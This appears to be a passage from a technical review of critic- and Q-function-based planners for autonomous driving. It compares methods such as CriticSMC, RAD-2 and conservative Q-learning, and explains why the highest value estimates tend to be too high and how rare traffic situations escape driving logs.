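A generator trained by imitation mostly proposes actions that human drivers take. If a critic only chooses among these proposals, the car stays fairly close to recorded driving, and the critic mostly rates actions similar to those in its training data.

Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues (2022), in *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo*, used this arrangement in CriticSMC to reduce the collisions of ITRA, an existing model of human driving. The method draws many possible actions from ITRA, computes a weight for each with the critic and then draws one action at random according to the weights. Its critic is a "soft" Q-function, which satisfies

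Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp Q(s′, a′)]

with a′ drawn from ITRA. The reward is 0 for a safe step and −1,000 for a collision. Since exp(−1,000) is practically zero, exp Q is close to the probability that ITRA would avoid a collision from then on, apart from the effect of discounting. Suppose ITRA proposes two actions, and these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5. CriticSMC then picks the safer action 66% of the time and the other 34%. Taking the maximum would always pick the safer one, but it would lose the variety of human driving, which ITRA is meant to reproduce.

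Like an ordinary Q-function, the soft Q-function has its own Bellman equation and is learned from temporal-difference errors, but its value is not the expected return.

The tests used recorded traffic from four places in the INTERACTION data set. CriticSMC either chose directly among 128 proposed actions or combined this with forward simulation of several possible drives. The table shows the percentage of collisions.

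| Location | ITRA alone | SAC | CriticSMC, direct choice | CriticSMC with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, Germany | 2.52 | 3.90 | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Intersection, US | 0.87 | 2.70 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Roundabout, US | 0.58 | 4.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Roundabout, Germany | 0.58 | 6.40 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Choosing among ITRA's proposals roughly halved collisions at the merge and cut them by 60 to 70% elsewhere. The actor trained with SAC was worse than plain imitation everywhere. At the intersection, SAC's average distance from the recorded human trajectories was about ten times ITRA's, while CriticSMC's was only 17% greater than ITRA's. But the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, which favours a planner that stays near the original human path. The version with simulation also used the simulator as a perfect model of the future, which a real car doesn't have.

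In a toy environment, increasing the number of proposals at each step from 1 to 1,024 reduced the infraction rate from 77.6% to 4.8%. With a single proposal, there were no alternatives for the critic to score.

#### RAD-2

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system of the same general type. Its generator is a diffusion model that learned from about 50,000 hours of human driving. It starts with random noise and turns it into a trajectory over several steps, producing 32 candidates for each decision. A second network, the discriminator, scores each candidate between 0 and 1, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

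The discriminator learns from complete simulated drives. The training program starts several drives from the same situation and gives each a reward for safety and progress. The safety part depends on the most dangerous moment of the drive, so safe driving the rest of the time can't offset a near-collision. The program compares each reward with the average of a group of four drives and raises the discriminator's scores for trajectories from the above-average drives.

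The discriminator is therefore a learned scoring model, not a Q-function. It isn't trained with a Bellman target, and a score of 0.8 doesn't represent any amount of return. The scores are useful only for comparing candidates, although the comparison does reflect what happened later in the simulated drives.

Gao and colleagues tested RAD-2 in BEV-Warp, a simulator that shifts the features computed from a recorded scene to match the car's new position. In 512 recorded situations, RAD-2 collided in 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for ResAD, a diffusion planner trained only by imitation. The rates for collisions that were the car's own fault were 9.2% for RAD-2 and 26.4% for ResAD. These rates are very high because the developers selected situations with an elevated risk of collision. The surrounding traffic also followed its recording, so some collisions may have occurred because another vehicle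 could not brake.

The discriminator accounts for only part of this improvement. Adding it to the unchanged generator reduced collisions from 53.3% to 33.7%. The rest came from improving the generator. The discriminator can select hard braking only if a candidate brakes hard, so when a simulated drive became dangerous, the program kept the path but shortened the distance travelled, and trained the generator to propose the slower version.

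In a second simulator, which renders realistic camera images, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% of 256 situations, compared with 26.9% for the best competing planner, Senna-2. The difference is about five situations, too few to show which planner collides less often. RAD-2's developers also drove it in city traffic and reported better perceived safety, which is weak evidence about collisions.

Increasing the number of candidates takes more computation and does not steadily improve safety. RAD-2's collision rate was 27.5% with 8 candidates, 23.4% with 32, 25.2% with 64 and 23.4% with 128. The share of drives that covered the full expected distance rose from 66.7% with 8 candidates to 81.4% with 128. A larger set is more likely to contain a good trajectory, but also more likely to contain one that the discriminator scores too highly.

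### Adjusting a proposal

If the best available proposal is nearly right, the planner can change it instead of looking for another. A critic is a differentiable function, so the planner can calculate how a small change in each part of the action would affect Q, and move the action accordingly:

a ← a + η∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here ∇ₐQ is the gradient, the direction in which Q rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose the action a is a speed, the proposal is 4 m/s, and the estimated value is Q = 8 − (a − 6)². The gradient at 4 is 4, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the speed to 4.4 m/s and the estimate from 4 to 5.44. Further steps approach 6 m/s. Training an actor uses the same gradient to change the network's parameters, whereas the planner here uses it to change one action when making a decision.

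Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the critic. A computer can process many proposals in parallel, but it must run each proposal's steps in order. How far the action moves from its proposal depends on the number and size of the steps. To keep the action close, the planner can maximise Q minus a penalty for distance from the proposal. With a penalty of (a − 4)², the best speed in the example is 5 m/s instead of 6 m/s.

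Gradient ascent can get stuck at the left turn. Turning promptly and stopping at the line may both be good, but stopping halfway across is terrible. A planner that starts with one good option and only moves uphill cannot cross the bad region to reach the other, so it still needs proposals of both kinds. The gradient can also lead the planner outside the region the data cover, where a higher estimate may not mean a better plan.

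CriticVLA adjusts proposals without using a Q-function. In *Judge, Then Drive*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built it on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into driving actions. The model first outputs a rough trajectory. It then writes a short assessment of six risks, including collisions, speed and traffic lights, and a recommendation such as reducing speed. Finally, it uses the assessment as an additional input to predict a correction to the trajectory.

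The training data contain 12.9 million rough trajectories. An automatic procedure compared each with expert driving and the surrounding scene to produce the correct assessment and correction. The critic therefore learns to imitate these annotations and does not estimate a return. *Judge, Then Drive* uses the symbol Q in its theory for a general measure of a trajectory's quality. Its main theorem guarantees a minimum quality after correction, and this minimum falls as the rough trajectory gets further from those in the training data.

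Yang and colleagues tested CriticVLA on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. It successfully completed 73.3% of the routes, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo, the strongest baseline. The first stage alone completed 70.6%, so the critic added only 2.7 percentage points, or about six routes. The main results do not include collision rates, so they do not show how much of the gain came from avoiding crashes. Success at unsignalised left and right turns rose from 60% to 100%, but the benchmark has only about five routes per scenario type.

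Correction takes considerable time, since a language model has to write out its assessment before the car gets its corrected trajectory. Repeating the process helped little. On 44 of the hardest routes, the success rate was 61.4% without correction, 72.7% after one round, 75.0% after two and 70.5% after three. The last three figures differ by only one or two routes.

### Searching forward to a learned value

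The fifth method combines a short simulation with a learned final value, as introduced above. TD-MPC, a standard example from outside driving, samples action sequences, simulates them with learned models, estimates the final value with a Q-function, and optimises the sum of simulated rewards and final value.

*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Alavilli, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned value a larger role. Its planner samples 100 possible drives across rough ground, using a simple model of how the vehicle responds to steering and throttle. Each drive is up to 40 metres long, with a waypoint every 4 metres. At each waypoint, a critic estimates how well the vehicle's own controller would cope with the terrain just ahead. The planner combines these values with the distance to the goal.

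Adding values at successive waypoints would normally count the same future several times. The developers avoided this by training the critic on episodes that end at the next waypoint, so each value covers only the stretch up to that waypoint. The critic estimates V, which doesn't take the action as a separate input. It doesn't need to, because the simulation has already determined which situation each action leads to.

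In a driving simulator, the planner reached the goal on 55 of 64 routes. A baseline that used hand-designed penalties for distance and steep slopes reached it on 35 and got stuck on 28. This is good evidence that a learned value can guide a forward search over difficult ground. The routes had no other vehicles, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of forward planning in traffic, which is predicting how other drivers will respond.

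This planner needs about 1,000 value estimates for each plan. In traffic, it would also have to predict how surrounding vehicles move, perhaps separately for each drive. The search can depart from recorded driving as far as its vehicle model allows. The search can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic or because the critic's value estimate for the final state is inaccurate.

### Valuing a trajectory and valuing a policy

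None of the five methods specifies what the car does after the first fraction of a second. A planner may rate a whole trajectory as if the car will follow it to the end, although the car will choose a new one long before then. The planner may instead rate the first part and assume that the car will revise its plan when it sees more.

Rezaee and colleagues express the difference in the training target. In simplified form, a critic that values a trajectory uses

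Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a)

with the same action a on both sides, because the car keeps to its plan. A critic that values a policy uses

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is whatever the policy chooses in the new state.

The left turn shows how this can change the ranking. As before, turning immediately at the unclear gap has a 1% risk of collision and is worth 4.9, while waiting is worth 8.49. Now suppose that in 90% of cases the oncoming driver leaves enough room and a collision can't happen. In the other 10%, a car that turns anyway has a 10% chance of a collision, so the overall risk is still 1%.

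The car has a further option. It can creep forward to the edge of the oncoming lane, at a cost of 0.5, and see from there whether the gap is large enough. If the car follows the trajectory to the end, it turns regardless of what it sees, and the value is

−0.5 + 4.9 = 4.4

If it can revise its decision, it completes the turn in the 90% of cases with enough room. In the rest it stops and waits for the clear gap, which is worth 8.49:

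−0.5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8.49 = 9.35

| Candidate | Value if followed to the end | Value if the car can revise |
|---|---|---|
| Turn at once | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Wait for the clear gap | 8.49 | 8.49 |
| Creep forward, then turn | 4.4 | 9.35 |

Creeping forward is the best candidate as the start of a flexible policy, although it is the worst as a fixed trajectory. Its advantage comes entirely from letting the car respond to information it doesn't have yet.

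The higher value for creeping forward is correct only if the car can recognise a bad gap and stop in time. If it sometimes turns into a bad gap instead, creeping forward is better than waiting only if the car recognises and stops for at least 83% of bad gaps. A critic trained in a simulator with perfect perception and short braking distances would overestimate the value of creeping forward.

Planners without Q-functions show the same effect. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) compared planners at a left turn. A cautious planner that could not plan to revise its actions later always waited for the oncoming car to pass. An overconfident version always reached its goal but sometimes drove unsafely. A planner that prepared different responses to the other driver's possible behaviour completed a near-expert turn more often than the cautious one. In *RACP* (2024), a planner that needed a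 single trajectory to be safe under every prediction could not complete a lane change, while planners with contingent plans could.

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) considers the left turn from the other side, where the automated car is going straight and an oncoming driver may turn across its path. Before the planner can know what the driver will do, it prepares both to proceed if the driver brakes and to yield if the driver does not.

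Rezaee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training otherwise identical critics with the two kinds of target. The car had to pass either a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view or a blind bend that sometimes hid a stationary vehicle. All four planners in the table chose actions using a low estimate of the return rather than the average. DQN is a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

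| Method and task | Collisions with trajectory values (%) | Collisions with policy values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-based, blind bend | 49.2 | 3.7 |
| SAC-based, crossing | 42.0 | 6.4 |
| DQN-based, blind bend | 38.2 | 14.5 |
| DQN-based, crossing | Car did not move | 10.1 |

The differences are probably large because a car that never revises its target speed can't slow down when a hazard appears. In the worst case, almost every way of moving forward then ends in a collision, so the estimates barely distinguish safer speeds from more dangerous ones. With policy values, the critic's estimates reflect that a slow approach leaves time to stop. But part of the improvement came from driving much more slowly, and a rule-based planner that allowed for hidden objects did better still, with no collisions at the bend and a 4.0% collision rate at the crossing.

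Many planners fall between the two definitions. TRAVL rates a complete trajectory but carries out only its first segment before choosing again. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch by having the car complete each trajectory while collecting training data, but saw no significant gain, perhaps because longer actions produced fewer examples. RAD-2 keeps each chosen trajectory for eight simulation steps during training, so that the reward reflects that choice rather than a rapid series of different ones. CriticSMC's values are calculated as if ITRA will drive unaided after the next action. Because they leave out the critic's help at later steps, they can make a recoverable situation look more dangerous than it is.

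Trajectory values learned from logs can also be too high, because the recorded drivers reacted to events as they drove. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* proves that, under a weak form of open-loop consistency, the resulting error is bounded for a policy that copies the recorded sequences. But under the same condition, a policy can perform arbitrarily poorly in the worst case if Q-learning selects the sequences with the highest values.

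## Why the highest estimate is often too high

The highest estimate tends to be too high even if the critic has no systematic error. Suppose ten candidates all have a true value of 5, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the candidate with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. Its estimate averages 6.54, about 1.54 points above its true value.

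The effect grows with the number of candidates, though more and more slowly.

| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

TRAVL compares roughly 10,000 trajectories at each decision, but similar trajectories tend to have similar errors, so the last row exaggerates the effect for such a planner. An error that raises all the estimates equally doesn't change which one is highest. With ten estimates, the highest estimate's average error falls from 1.54 to 0.49 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9.

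Overrating one candidate does harm when the candidates differ in value and the critic's estimates are less accurate for some than for others, but not when there are ten equally good candidates. In the left-turn example, waiting is worth 8.49 and turning immediately is worth 4.9. If both estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, turning gets the higher estimate only about 0.6% of the time. If the gap is of an unfamiliar kind and the error for turning has a standard deviation of 4, turning gets the higher estimate 19% of the time, even though its estimate is still right on average. In those cases, its estimate averages about 10.4, which is more than a turn with no risk of collision would be worth.

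### Two results about the winner

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about this effect. Its driving planner scores action sequences with a learned model of traffic, but the results apply equally to choosing the highest Q-value.

For each candidate a, let J(a) be the estimated value, T(a) the true value, and e(a) = J(a) − T(a) the error. Let c be the candidate that the planner chooses and b the one that is truly best. The planner chooses c because

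J(c) ≥ J(b)

Each estimate is the true value plus the error, so

T(c) + e(c) ≥ T(b) + e(b)

Rearranging this gives a bound on T(b) − T(c), the loss from choosing c instead of b:

0 ≤ T(b) − T(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b) ≤ |e(c)| + |e(b)|

The loss can't be negative, because b is the best candidate. It also can't exceed the combined size of the errors at c and b, however large the errors at the other candidates are.

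To get the result about averages, suppose the model is unbiased, which means that if we trained it many times on fresh data, its error at any fixed candidate would average zero. The best candidate b stays the same each time because the true values don't depend on the training, so e(b) averages zero. The chosen candidate c changes with the errors, so e(c) need not average zero. Taking the average of each side of the inequality gives

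E[e(c)] ≥ E[T(b) − T(c)] ≥ 0

The planner therefore overestimates the value of its chosen action, on average, by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. At the unfamiliar gap, for example, the average overestimate is 1.13 and the average loss is 0.69. Qu and colleagues identify this result as the optimizer's curse, which they credit to Smith and Winkler (2006).

The bound on the loss holds for biased models too, but it doesn't show how large the two errors are. A low average error over all candidates is little reassurance, because if a critic rates 9,999 trajectories almost perfectly and badly overrates one, the planner will choose that one. A more thorough search doesn't help either. Qu and colleagues show that as the number of sampled candidates grows, their search converges on the sequence with the highest score, and any remaining loss comes from the model's errors.

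### How an error spreads to earlier decisions

Q-learning also takes a maximum during training, because its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If the next state offers ten equally good actions with errors like those above, the target is too high by 1.54γ on average. Training on this target raises the estimate for the earlier action, and the maximum one step further back adds more error. With γ = 0.99 and new independent errors at each step, the excess reaches about 14.6 after ten steps. It normally grows more slowly in a real network, because the errors are correlated and known outcomes at the end of an episode help correct the estimates.

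ICDP averages the estimates over the policy's own actions, so its target doesn't use the maximum. But if training also moves the policy towards actions with high estimates, the policy will increasingly pick overrated actions, and the averages will be too high as well.

Actions outside the coverage do the most damage. Suppose the car could also accelerate hard through the clear gap, which no driver in the log did. The true value of this action is 2, but the critic extrapolates 14. The target for waiting at the unclear gap is then −1 + 14 = 13 instead of 8.49, even if the log contains thousands of records of waiting. More training on the same log will not correct this, because no record shows what happens after accelerating hard. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (Park, 2026) describes the same process, in which overestimates for unrecorded actions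 corrupt the values of recorded ones.

In online learning, the program would try the overrated action, crash and lower its estimate. A program learning from a driving log can't correct itself this way because, as Qu and colleagues point out, logs of competent driving rarely contain failures.

### The highest Q-values lay farthest from the data

A planner that adjusts its actions by following the gradient of Q is especially likely to leave the region its training data covers, because it isn't limited to a fixed set of candidates. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated robot manipulation. The policy imitates recorded behaviour and, like RAD-2's generator, builds each action step by step from random noise. At each step, a critic's gradient steers the action towards a higher Q-value.

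The researchers compared several ways of calculating the gradient. One method calculates it at the unfinished action, which is still partly noise and unlike the actions in the critic's training data. This method produced the highest estimated Q-values, higher even than sampling many finished actions and keeping the one the critic rated best, but the robot performed poorly. Over 20 tasks, this method's actions were also the farthest from the nearest recorded action.

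The proposed method, QGF, calculates the gradient at a prediction of the finished action. Its actions had lower estimated Q-values but completed the tasks considerably more often.

The method that used unfinished actions steered towards the wrong action in a one-dimensional example even with an exact Q-function, so overestimation wasn't its only problem. But poor steering alone would not produce the highest estimates, so the high estimates, distance from the data and poor results together are good evidence that the method exploited errors in the critic.

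### Remedies during training

A simple remedy is to train two critics from different random starting points and use the lower estimate for each candidate. With ten equally good candidates and independent errors, this reduces the average overestimate for the highest-scoring candidate from 1.54 to 0.67. But both critics learn from the same data, so their errors are rarely independent. If both extrapolate to a value of 14 for accelerating hard, the lower estimate is still 14.

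*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses the lower of two critics' estimates, calculated as their average minus half the difference between them. When computing a training target, the method shifts the next action slightly in the direction that raises this lower estimate. The targets then rely less on actions for which the critics' estimates differ widely. Larger groups of critics can give a fuller measure of how much the estimates vary.

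Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions directly. It adds a penalty to the usual temporal-difference loss:

L = α(E[Q(s, a_policy)] − E[Q(s, a_recorded)]) + L_TD

Here a_policy is an action drawn from the current policy, a_recorded is the action in the data, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy favours accelerating hard, with an estimate of 14, and the recorded action is a turn, with an estimate of 9, the penalty is 5α. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the estimate for accelerating and raising the estimate for the turn. The temporal-difference loss limits how far the estimate for the turn can rise.

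Conservative Q-learning has no comparable limit on how far it can lower the other estimate. *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) compares several critics trained on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. Conservative Q-learning produced values and gradients several orders of magnitude larger than the other methods did, and such steep gradients can make an actor's training unstable. Cal-QL, a later version of conservative Q-learning, stops lowering an estimate once it falls to the value of a reference policy.

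Another approach leaves the critic alone and keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. One common objective maximises the expected return minus β times a measure of how far the policy's action probabilities are from those in the data. Its solution is

π(a|s) ∝ π_data(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Suppose recorded drivers waited at a certain kind of gap 99% of the time and turned the other 1%. The critic correctly values waiting at 8.49 but overrates turning at 12. A planner that chose the action with the highest estimate would always turn. With β = 1, the policy turns 25% of the time, and with β = 5 it turns 2% of the time. An action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero, no matter how high its estimate is. The policy also reproduces faults in the recorded driving, which is a problem if the data come from a poor driver.

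Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions during training. Its target is r + γV(s′), where V is a separate estimate fitted only to the Q-values of recorded actions. To fit V, the program weights each squared error by τ if the Q-value is above V and by 1 − τ if it is below, with τ greater than 0.5. If two actions with values 4 and 8 are equally common in a state, their average is 6, but τ = 0.9 gives V = 7.6, which is close to the value of the better action.

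This protects the training targets. But as Park notes, a planner that samples new candidates at decision time still has to compare actions outside the data.

### Discarding the highest values

Park's remedy applies at that point. Before taking the maximum, the planner discards every candidate whose estimate exceeds

F = P₇₅ + 0.5(P₇₅ − P₂₅)

where P₂₅ and P₇₅ are the lower and upper quartiles of the candidates' estimates. If the quartiles are 6 and 8, the limit is 9. The planner ignores a candidate with an estimate of 12 and can choose one with 8.8. The rule needs no second critic and no extra training.

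Park tested it on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, with 20 scenes per task. A critic chose among 16 action sequences. Either all 16 came from one imitation policy for robots, π0.5 or GR00T N1.5, or eight came from each.

| Source of the sequences | Success without a critic (%) | Success with the highest estimate (%) | Success after discarding high values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
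| GR00T N1.5 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Both | – | 64.7 | 75.8 |

Taking the maximum over the pool was worse than using GR00T N1.5 without any critic. With the discarding rule, success on the pool fell from 75.8% with 16 candidates to 67.2% with 64. RAD-2 also gained little safety from larger candidate sets.

The rule beat the plain maximum with every critic and set of candidates that Park compared, though each critic was trained only once. It isn't clear that the rule works by detecting errors. The planner passed over the highest-rated candidate in about 81% of decisions, but by a rough calculation, a limit this tight would reject the top candidate about three-quarters of the time even if the 16 estimates followed a normal distribution. The rule mostly replaces the highest-rated candidate with one ranked second to fourth.

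That could be dangerous in a car. Suppose a child runs into the road, and 15 of the 16 candidates lead to a collision and have estimates near −490. The remaining candidate stops the car in time and has an estimate of 9. The limit is then close to −490, so the rule discards the only safe option. A driving planner would need a way to distinguish an overrated candidate from one that is much better than the rest.

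### Toyota's test of expert-like regularisation

*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) tests a driving policy trained with behaviour regularisation, an extra training term that pulls the policy towards chosen behaviour. The tests use NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from nuScenes recordings. The simulator changes the images as the car leaves the recorded path, so the planner's actions affect the images it receives next.

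The planner takes camera images and the car's own motion as input and chooses among 4,096 trajectories, obtained by grouping similar human trajectories. An actor gives each trajectory a probability, and a critic gives each a Q-value. The actor and critic both start from an imitation model, VADv2, and then learn from a fixed data set.

To create that data set, the researchers ran older planners in the training scenes, usually adding random noise to their trajectories. Each run continued until the scene ended or the car collided, left the road or left its route. Unlike ordinary driving logs, the data therefore contain many failures. A policy kept close to this behaviour would learn to copy those failures.

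The researchers instead kept the policy close to what a human might have done from the same position. For each state, the program finds the two nearest points on the human driver's recorded path, blends the trajectories that the human followed from those points, and picks the most similar of the 4,096 options. In simplified form, the actor's objective is

E[A(s, a) log π(a|s)] + α E[log π(a_E|s)]

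where A is the advantage of action a over the policy's average action, a_E is the expert-like trajectory and α is the weight of the regularisation. The program holds A fixed while it adjusts the actor. The reward also includes a small penalty for distance from the expert-like trajectory and a penalty of 10 for a collision or for leaving the road or route.

The researchers tested the planners on 137 general scenes and 20 safety-critical ones, in which another vehicle approaches from the side or front or blocks the car's path. In the table, "low noise" and "high noise" mean that the random changes to the trajectories in the data had standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4, respectively.

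| Planner | Collisions, general (%) | Route completed, general (%) | Collisions, safety-critical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, imitation | 61.3 | 57.4 | 83.0 |
| VAD, imitation | 67.2 | 55.8 | 83.1 |
| SparseDrive, imitation | 81.8 | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| VADv2, imitation | 73.0 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| VADv2, imitation of expert-like trajectories | 66.4 | 31.8 | 38.2 |
| Offline learning, close to the recorded policy | 69.3 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
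| Offline learning, expert-like, low and high noise | 51.1 | 52.8 | 29.9 |
| Offline learning, expert-like, low noise and random driving | 35.8 | 72.0 | 74.7 |

The main version, which learned from low-noise and high-noise driving, had fewer collisions than any imitation planner in both sets of scenes. Much of the improvement in the safety-critical scenes came from the expert-like trajectories. Imitating them without a Q-function reduced VADv2's collision rate from 65.9% to 38.2%, and adding offline reinforcement learning reduced it to 29.9%. The Q-function contributed more in the general scenes, where it reduced the collision rate from 66.4% to 51.1% while the car completed much more of its route.

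The policy that stayed close to the recorded planners had the lowest collision rate in the safety-critical scenes, largely because it made little progress. In general driving, it completed only 16% of its route. Even the main version had a collision in about half of the general scenes, a rate that is high partly because it includes hitting barriers and road edges as well as other road users. None of these planners was close to safe enough for a real road.

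Changing the weight α showed how much the policy depended on regularisation.

| Weight α | Route completed, general (%) | Collisions, safety-critical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 87.3 |
| 0.1 | 52.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.2 | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| 0.4 | 55.3 | 35.9 |
| 1.0 | 45.6 | 48.8 |

Without regularisation, the policy crashed in 87.3% of the safety-critical tests. Noguchi and Yamamoto attribute this to the actor choosing actions outside the data that the critic had overrated. That is plausible, but they did not compare the estimated returns with the actual ones. The regularisation also teaches the policy something about good driving, so removing it takes away more than protection against overestimates. Giving the regularisation too much weight also did harm, probably because it left the critic too little influence.

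Changes to the reward also had large effects. With α = 0.2, removing the penalty for distance from the expert-like trajectory cut route completion from 46.5% to 26.5%. Halving the penalty for collisions and other failures raised the safety-critical collision rate from 28.1% to 46.2%. Doubling that penalty also raised the collision rate, to 37.2%, and reduced route completion.

More varied data did not reliably make the policy safer. Training on completely random driving gave a safety-critical collision rate of 74.2%. The researchers suggest that when most recorded actions are absurd, such as swerving on a straight road, the critic gives driving straight ahead a high value by comparison, even when the car should stop. In data from less random driving, ordinary actions lead to collisions more often, which makes the critic's estimates more cautious.

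The results also changed erratically with the mixture of data. Training on low-noise and high-noise driving together gave a collision rate of 28.1%, and training only on driving with even less noise gave 30.6%. Combining all three gave 51.2%. With only 20 safety-critical scenes and no reported repeats of the training, chance may explain some of these differences. The jump from 29.9% to 87.3% when regularisation was removed is much harder to explain that way.

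### When an unfamiliar action is the right one

A critic that lowers its estimates for all unfamiliar actions will undervalue good actions that are rare in the data, such as an emergency swerve or creeping forward at a junction. The swerve may be almost absent from a log because emergencies are rare, and creeping forward may be rare because most drivers waited. By the bound derived above, underrating the best candidate can cause as much loss as overrating a bad one.

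*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, a method that aims to penalise only the unfamiliar actions that are harmful. DOSER trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded states. To test whether an action is familiar, it adds noise to the action and uses the first model to restore it. A large difference between the original and restored versions indicates an unfamiliar action.

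A learned model then predicts the state that the unfamiliar action would lead to. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action leads to, the training program raises the unfamiliar action's Q-value. Otherwise, it pushes the Q-value towards the lowest possible return.

On nine data sets from simulated walking and running robots, DOSER's average score was 93.2, compared with 77.6 for conservative Q-learning. Most of that advantage remained when Wang and colleagues kept the same detector but penalised all unfamiliar actions, which gave an average of about 91.6. Penalising only the harmful ones raised the average to about 92.1, and also rewarding the promising ones raised it to 93.2.

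The method would be harder to apply in traffic because, to judge an unfamiliar turn, it has to predict how the oncoming driver will respond, and the log may contain no example of that. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, the next state will look familiar and valuable, and the program will reward a dangerous action.

Choi and Xu's method, RankQ, teaches the critic an order of preference among actions. For states from successful attempts, the recorded action should have a higher value than a slightly altered copy, which should beat a more heavily altered copy, which should in turn beat a random action. The recorded action should also beat one taken from an unrelated state. For states from failed attempts, the method requires only that the recorded action beat a random one. Each comparison adds the loss

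log(1 + exp(Q(s, a_worse) − Q(s, a_better)))

The loss becomes small once the values are clearly in the right order, so it doesn't keep lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions, as conservative Q-learning can. The loss also makes Q rise towards actions that succeeded, which gives an actor a useful gradient to follow.

Choi and Xu used RankQ to improve an imitation policy for stacking cubes, first on recorded attempts and then through further practice in simulation. In simulation, RankQ's success rate was 13.7 percentage points higher than Cal-QL's. On a real robot, the original policy succeeded in 43.1% of 72 trials and Cal-QL in 84.7%. A RankQ policy from partway through training succeeded in 88.9%, only three more trials than Cal-QL, and the fully trained RankQ policy succeeded in 84.7%, the same as Cal-QL. The fully trained policy had learned to drop the cube from a height, which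 worked in the simulator but made a real cube bounce.

RankQ assumes that actions close to a successful one are usually better than actions further away, but acknowledges that this can fail where small changes in an action lead to very different outcomes. Driving has many such cases, including the left turn, where the worst options lie between two good ones.

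## What value estimates miss in rare traffic situations

The remedies described so far mostly guard against actions missing from the data. They offer little protection when the data include an action but not its worst outcome, which can easily happen in rare traffic situations.

People often use "rare" for four properties. A situation is rare if it seldom occurs on the road. It is unfamiliar if the model's training data represent it poorly. It is dangerous if a small mistake could cause serious harm, and unpredictable if the same action can lead to very different outcomes for reasons the car cannot observe.

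| Situation | Rare | Unfamiliar | Dangerous | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crashed cars standing still in the lane | Yes | Usually | Not at low speed | No |
| A quiet roundabout, for a planner trained in a city without any | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fast oncoming traffic on a two-lane road | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| A pedestrian hesitating at a crossing, with the car approaching slowly | No | No | No | Yes |

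A designer can make a situation more familiar to the policy without making it more common on the road or more predictable. For example, DriveRL's simulator makes sudden braking familiar to the policy, though it remains rare on the road. Even if more data makes a roundabout familiar, what a pedestrian will do there remains uncertain.

A planner can fail in rare scenes that aren't especially dangerous. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) added obstacles, accident sites, jaywalkers and required lane changes to nuPlan scenes. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary scenes and 42 on the 80 altered ones, while DTPP, a learned planner, fell from 73 to 25. PDM-Closed scored 0 at the accident sites. In the example the researchers show, it stopped behind the wrecks, and the benchmark gives no points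 to a car that gets stuck.

### A collision that never reached the data

In the left-turn example, turning at the unclear gap causes a collision 1% of the time. If a log contains 100 such turns, the chance that none ended in a collision is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, every recorded turn has a return of 10, and a critic that fits the data perfectly values turning at 10. Waiting is worth 8.49, so the car turns, even though the true value of turning is 4.9.

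| Collisions in 100 turns | Probability (%) | Estimate for turning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 18.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 or more | 7.9 | −5.3 or lower |

The estimate is exactly right when averaged over many such logs. But a car drives with a critic trained on one log, and in more than a third of cases that log makes a bad turn look ideal. A 95% chance of recording at least one collision takes about 300 turns, or about 3,000 at the clear gap, where the risk is 0.1%.

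Raising the collision penalty does not help if the log contains no collisions. The next table shows results for different penalties, with everything else kept the same.

| Collision penalty | True value of turning | True value of waiting | Estimate for turning, no collisions in 100 | Estimate for turning, two collisions in 100 | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.4 | 8.94 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
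| 500 | 4.9 | 8.49 | 10 | −0.2 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | −40.1 | 3.99 | 10 | −90.2 | 49.8 |

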